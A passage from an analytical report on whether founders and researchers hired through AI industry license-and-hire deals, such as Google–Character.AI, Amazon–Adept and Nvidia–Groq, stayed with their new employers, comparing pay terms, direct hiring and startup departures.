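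A fair test would compare researchers who arrived through these deals with equally prominent researchers the same companies hired directly at about the same time, but both groups are small. If ten leaders moved through license-and-hire deals and the three-year gap was 9 percentage points, as in Kim's study, the deals would cause about one extra departure.

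## Did the leaders hired through other AI license deals stay?

Some have stayed, but most of the deals are too recent to judge. Of the leaders hired through the four oldest deals, Noam Shazeer and David Luan left in less than two years. Luan, the former chief executive of the startup Adept, was hired by Amazon in 2024. Mustafa Suleyman has been at Microsoft for 32 months. Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of the robotics startup Covariant, was still at Amazon after 23 months, when public reports last confirmed his job. Everyone hired through the later deals has served for less time than Shazeer or Luan did.

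### The main deals since 2024

The table lists one leader for each deal. If a leader's job was last confirmed before November 2026, the last column also shows how long they would have served by early December, assuming they are still there.

| Buyer and startup | Date | Reported price | Form | Leader and latest known job | Months served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | License and hiring | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI (November 2026) | 32 |
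| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | Not disclosed | Non-exclusive license and hiring | David Luan, left in February 2026 | About 20 |
| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive license and hiring | Noam Shazeer, announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026 | 22 |
| Amazon, Covariant | August 2024 | Not disclosed | Non-exclusive license and hiring | Pieter Abbeel, head of frontier model research (July 2026) | 23, or 27 if still there |
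| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Purchase of 49% of the company, and hiring | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer (November 2026) | 17 |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive license and hiring | Varun Mohan, head of Google's Antigravity team (April 2026) | 9, or about 17 if still there |
| Nvidia, Enfabrica | September 2025 | More than $900 million | License and hiring | Enfabrica's chief executive, current job unconfirmed | Up to 14 |
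| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Non-exclusive license and hiring | Jonathan Ross, chief software architect (March 2026) | About 3, or 11 if still there |
| Nvidia, Essential AI | June 2026 | Not reported | Acquihire of the team | Ashish Vaswani, job at Nvidia not reported | Up to 6 |

The Scale AI deal is the least similar to Google's, because Meta bought almost half of the company. McKay's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang* gives the price as $14.3 billion. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and still had that title in late November 2026, according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

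Google's deal with Windsurf, which makes AI tools for programmers, is a closer match. OpenAI had been about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, according to Oneindia's *Who Is Varun Mohan?*, before Google licensed its technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan. The $2.4 billion deal covered both license fees and compensation, according to LittleSis' *Varun Mohan*, so some of the money may have been pay that Mohan and his colleagues could earn only by staying, but the split isn't public. Mohan was still building Antigravity, Google's coding software, when he appeared on Kleiner Perkins' podcast *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* in April 2026.

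Nvidia made three of the nine deals. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) mention the Enfabrica deal in a letter to Nvidia. Enfabrica makes technology for connecting large numbers of AI chips. Axios describes the Essential AI deal as the kind of consolidation people expect among startups. Vaswani was one of Shazeer's co-authors on the transformer paper.

### Why Luan left Amazon while Abbeel stayed

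Luan and Abbeel are the most useful pair to compare because Amazon hired both through similar deals two months apart. It took about two-thirds of Adept's staff, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, but only about a quarter of Covariant's, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*.

Luan and four other Adept co-founders joined a group at Amazon that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported that Rohit Prasad ran the group. In December 2024 Amazon set up an AGI Lab in San Francisco under Luan. Its first major release was Nova Act, an AI model that carries out tasks in a web browser. Amazon introduced Nova Act in March 2025 and made it generally available that December.

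Most of the founding team had left by the time Luan resigned. GeekWire checked the co-founders' LinkedIn profiles then and found that Erich Elsen had left after four months and was working at the software company Databricks. Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye had each left after about a year and were at Meta. Only Kelsey Szot was still at Amazon. The median stay for the five co-founders was therefore about a year, much shorter than Luan's.

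Luan wrote that he was leaving because, "with AGI so close", he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities, and he had "a bet for what's next". He also described his career as a series of early bets, including work on OpenAI's first GPT models. People with that history may be hard for any employer to keep, because they prefer starting projects to running established ones.

A reorganization two months earlier may have contributed to Luan's departure. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo, which Amazon published, that Prasad was leaving. Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for 27 years, would run a larger organization that included the AGI group, and Abbeel would lead the team that builds Amazon's base models. Luan had lost the boss he joined under, and another startup founder had received one of the most important research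 jobs in the group. But Luan didn't complain about this, and wrote that Amazon had offered him opportunities to take on more work.

Nobody has reported why Abbeel stayed, but he had good reasons to. Amazon promoted him after less than 16 months and let him continue his robotics work. It could also use his research on a much larger scale than Covariant could, which may matter more to a robotics researcher than a bonus. Amazon had more than 750,000 robots, compared with the hundreds that Covariant maintained.

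In July 2026 Amazon cut jobs across its AGI group and closed the San Francisco site. GeekWire reported that more than a dozen of the employees Amazon had hired from Adept had left by then, and that research on Amazon's most advanced models would continue under Abbeel. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* that Amazon is moving resources to a new project led by a robotics expert, presumably Abbeel.

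Amazon may have closed the site partly because Luan and his colleagues had gone, or Luan may have left because he saw Amazon losing interest in the lab. In the second case, more retention pay would have kept him in a job that was about to disappear. Amazon hasn't published either man's contract, so Abbeel may also simply have had more unvested pay than Luan.

Abbeel is one of three Covariant founders who joined Amazon. The others were Peter Chen, Covariant's chief executive, and Rocky Duan, its chief technology officer. Public reports don't confirm whether Chen or Duan was still there in 2026, so it's unclear whether Amazon kept Covariant's leadership.

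### Suleyman's changed job at Microsoft

Suleyman has served the longest of anyone in the table, but he no longer does everything Microsoft hired him to do. When he arrived in March 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in a letter that Suleyman would run Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and its other consumer AI work. Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026) reproduces an account of the letter. Herrera's *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Jacob Andreou was running Copilot and Nadella was relying on him to improve it.

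Abhijith M B (2026) reported in *Really, really nervous* that Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November, so the deal had kept him at the company. That doesn't show he kept the most valuable job, since a large employer can retain someone and still give their original work to another person.

Amazon, by contrast, gave Abbeel a broader job than the robotics work he came to do, so his time there so far probably understates what Amazon got from the Covariant deal. A table that lists only months of service doesn't show this difference between his stay and Suleyman's.

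### What Nvidia paid Groq's staff to stay

More is public about pay in the Groq deal than in any of the others. Groq designed chips for inference, which means running AI models that companies have already trained. About 90% of its employees were to join Nvidia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), on these terms:

- Nvidia's money paid for vested Groq shares in cash, at the deal's $20 billion valuation.
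- Employees who moved received the same value for their unvested shares, but in Nvidia stock that vests on a schedule.
- About 50 of them received cash for all their shares, including the unvested ones.
- Anyone who had worked at Groq for less than a year no longer had to wait for their first shares to vest.

Only the Nvidia stock gives these employees a financial reason to stay. The 50 or so people who received only cash for their old shares have no such reason unless Nvidia gave them new awards.

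Nvidia was also to pay in stages, with about 85% of the money upfront, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of the year. This schedule probably wasn't meant to retain staff, because it applied to most shareholders, including investors who would never work for Nvidia.

Ross, Groq's founder, received an estimated $950 million in cash after taxes, according to *We Almost Didn't Do It* (Liu, 2026). His stake of about 9% would have been worth $1.8 billion at the full valuation. Much of the difference went to tax, because a license payment is taxed as the startup's income and again when shareholders receive it. Ross also got unvested Nvidia stock, probably a large part of the estimated $3 billion that Nvidia set aside for Groq's former employees. He therefore had enough cash to leave whenever he liked, but would lose a large stock award if he did.

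Nvidia may depend less on Ross than Google did on Shazeer. Less than three months after its deal with Groq, Nvidia announced a product that combined Groq's chips with its own, and said the chips were in full production. A chip design is still useful after its inventor leaves, at least until competitors produce something better. The language models Google licensed from Character.AI went out of date much sooner.

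The terms also caused a dispute among the people they were supposed to reward. In October 2026, former Groq engineers sued the company's board, alleging that it had kept billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). Even a $20 billion deal can leave staff feeling cheated, which gives them less reason to stay.

### DeepMind, a full purchase with more independence

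Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Demis Hassabis ran it for more than 12 years, until August 2026, and is still its chair. No leader hired through a license-and-hire deal has served even a quarter as long.

Google's purchase of DeepMind looks far cheaper than the Character.AI deal. It cost Google a little over $50 million for each year Hassabis ran the lab, compared with about $1.4 billion for each year Shazeer stayed. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference. But Google also spent heavily on DeepMind after buying it, and the difference reflects the rise in what companies pay for AI as much as the form of either deal.

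Hassabis may have stayed so long partly because DeepMind was independent. Google ran it as a separate research lab in London for nine years before merging it with Google Brain in 2023. This fits Kim's finding that buyers kept more acquired workers when the startup remained a separate unit. Hassabis could pursue the research he had founded DeepMind to do, with far more money and computing power than he could have raised by himself in 2014.

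However, he stayed for three years after the merger, when the lab had much less independence. He also had fewer places to go in the early years. OpenAI didn't exist when Google bought DeepMind, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. When Shazeer returned to Google, several very rich companies wanted people like him.

DeepMind co-founder Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection that year. So he eventually left after a full purchase, but he has stayed after Inflection's license-and-hire deal. That is the opposite of what we would expect if full purchases kept leaders and license deals did not.

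DeepMind is also a famous example partly because Hassabis stayed. Founders who left two years after Google bought their companies get little attention. To test whether acquisitions that leave a company independent keep founders better than license-and-hire deals do, a study would have to follow all the founders from both kinds of deals.

### Meta's direct hires

A company can also recruit researchers directly with very large pay offers, without making a deal with their startup. Meta did this in 2025, when it was building a group to develop superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human abilities. Its reported offers reached hundreds of millions of dollars and in some cases more than a billion, according to Kahn and Goldman. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work under the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang its head, according to Fortune (2025).

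Axios reported that several of the best-known recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Wang, who arrived through the Scale AI deal, stayed longer. But he ran the group they worked in, so the comparison is weak evidence about the deal's effect.

No public count shows how many researchers Meta recruited this way or how many left, so nobody can calculate a departure rate. The nearest substitute is Zeki's data on all of Meta's AI researchers and advanced engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta hired about three of them for each one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Meta's ratio is low for a company that was spending so much on recruitment, though Anthropic's is high partly because it was growing quickly from a smaller base.

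Large offers may also attract the people most likely to leave for another large offer. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about new staff joining for the money instead of the company's mission.

A company that hires directly can stop paying when a recruit leaves early, because most of a large offer is usually shares that haven't vested. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer may have paid most of the money to the startup's shareholders at the start, and it can't get that money back. Meta gave up some of the advantage of direct hiring by letting some shares vest unusually fast.

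The disadvantage of direct hiring is that it brings in people one at a time. Adept's founders had already worked together, and a company that recruited them individually might have got only one or two. Amazon paid for the whole founding team, but only one of the five stayed for more than about 20 months, so they worked together there for a fairly short time.

### Founders who leave their own startups

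If founders usually stayed with the companies they started, their departures from Google and Amazon would look like a consequence of the deals. The record of Thinking Machines Lab makes that harder to believe. Its chief executive, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, but four co-founders left within about a year:

- Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025.
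- Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, went with them.
- Lilian Weng left in mid-2026, and The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI too.

These people had chosen Thinking Machines, helped set its direction and presumably owned valuable stakes in it. Nobody had bought the company or moved them to a new employer. In late 2025 the startup was discussing a funding round at a $50 billion valuation, which would have made a 1% stake worth $500 million, although the holder couldn't easily have sold it.

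Kahn and Goldman give several likely reasons for the January departures. Larger companies could offer more cash, shares that seemed less risky, and more chips for research. Thinking Machines had released only one product, a tool for adapting existing AI models, and some employees were frustrated that its plans were unclear. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz joined the part of OpenAI that makes products, which suggests they wanted to work on something closer to release. A former OpenAI researcher also suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising, since investors don't like founders leaving.

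Zoph had left OpenAI again by late June, about five months after he returned, and his reasons aren't known. Safe Superintelligence also lost a leader in 2025, when Meta hired away its chief executive, Daniel Gross, who had co-founded the startup with OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

These cases suggest that many departures happen because a small number of people are in high demand, however they joined their employer. The comparison is imperfect because a startup with few products is a riskier place to work than Google or Amazon. Still, Shazeer might have moved even if Google had never made its offer.

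### How much nine deals can show

Two of the nine leaders in the table (22%) have left. That figure understates how many leave within two years, because five of the deals are less than two years old. Among the four older deals, two leaders left within two years, one stayed longer, and Abbeel was about a month short of two years when his job was last confirmed.

With only four cases, the results so far can't show whether these deals usually keep leaders or lose them. If each leader had a 30% chance of leaving within two years, two or more of the four would still leave about 35% of the time. If the chance were 70%, two or fewer would leave, also about 35% of the time.

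License-and-hire deals could be linked with early departures even if they don't cause them. Companies use these deals for people they especially want, who are also the people competitors will try hardest to recruit. A founder who doesn't expect to stay long may also insist on a deal that pays cash at closing. The employer matters too. Shazeer left while Gemini was behind its competitors, and Luan left an organization that was about to shrink, so both might have left even if they had joined through ordinary recruitment.

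Press coverage creates another bias. It probably exaggerates how often famous leaders leave and misses many departures among the people who came with them. Shazeer's resignation was news around the world, while few reporters would write a story about Abbeel staying at Amazon for another month. Elsen, Odena and Nye attracted far less attention than Luan, and the record of their departures comes from a reporter who looked at their profiles.

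A fairer study would list everyone who moved in each deal and check at fixed dates whether each person still worked for the buyer. The buyers could easily do this with their payroll records, but they have little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

Even then, the people who are still in their jobs would be hard to count. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the study ends before the outcome is known. Suleyman has stayed at least 32 months, and he could leave after 33 months or ten years. Recording his stay as exactly 32 months would understate it, and calling him a long-term success would assume that he will stay.

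These results can change quickly. In January 2026, the table would have listed both Luan and Shazeer as still in their jobs. Luan resigned the next month and Shazeer five months later. Wang has now served about as long as Shazeer had at the start of 2026.

Unvested pay is another reason to wait before judging, since none of these leaders has served long enough for a standard four-year share award to vest in full. Those who remain may be staying because they like their jobs or because they are waiting for their shares. It will be easier to tell once a four-year award would have fully vested, in March 2028 for Suleyman, mid-2029 for Wang and December 2029 for Ross.
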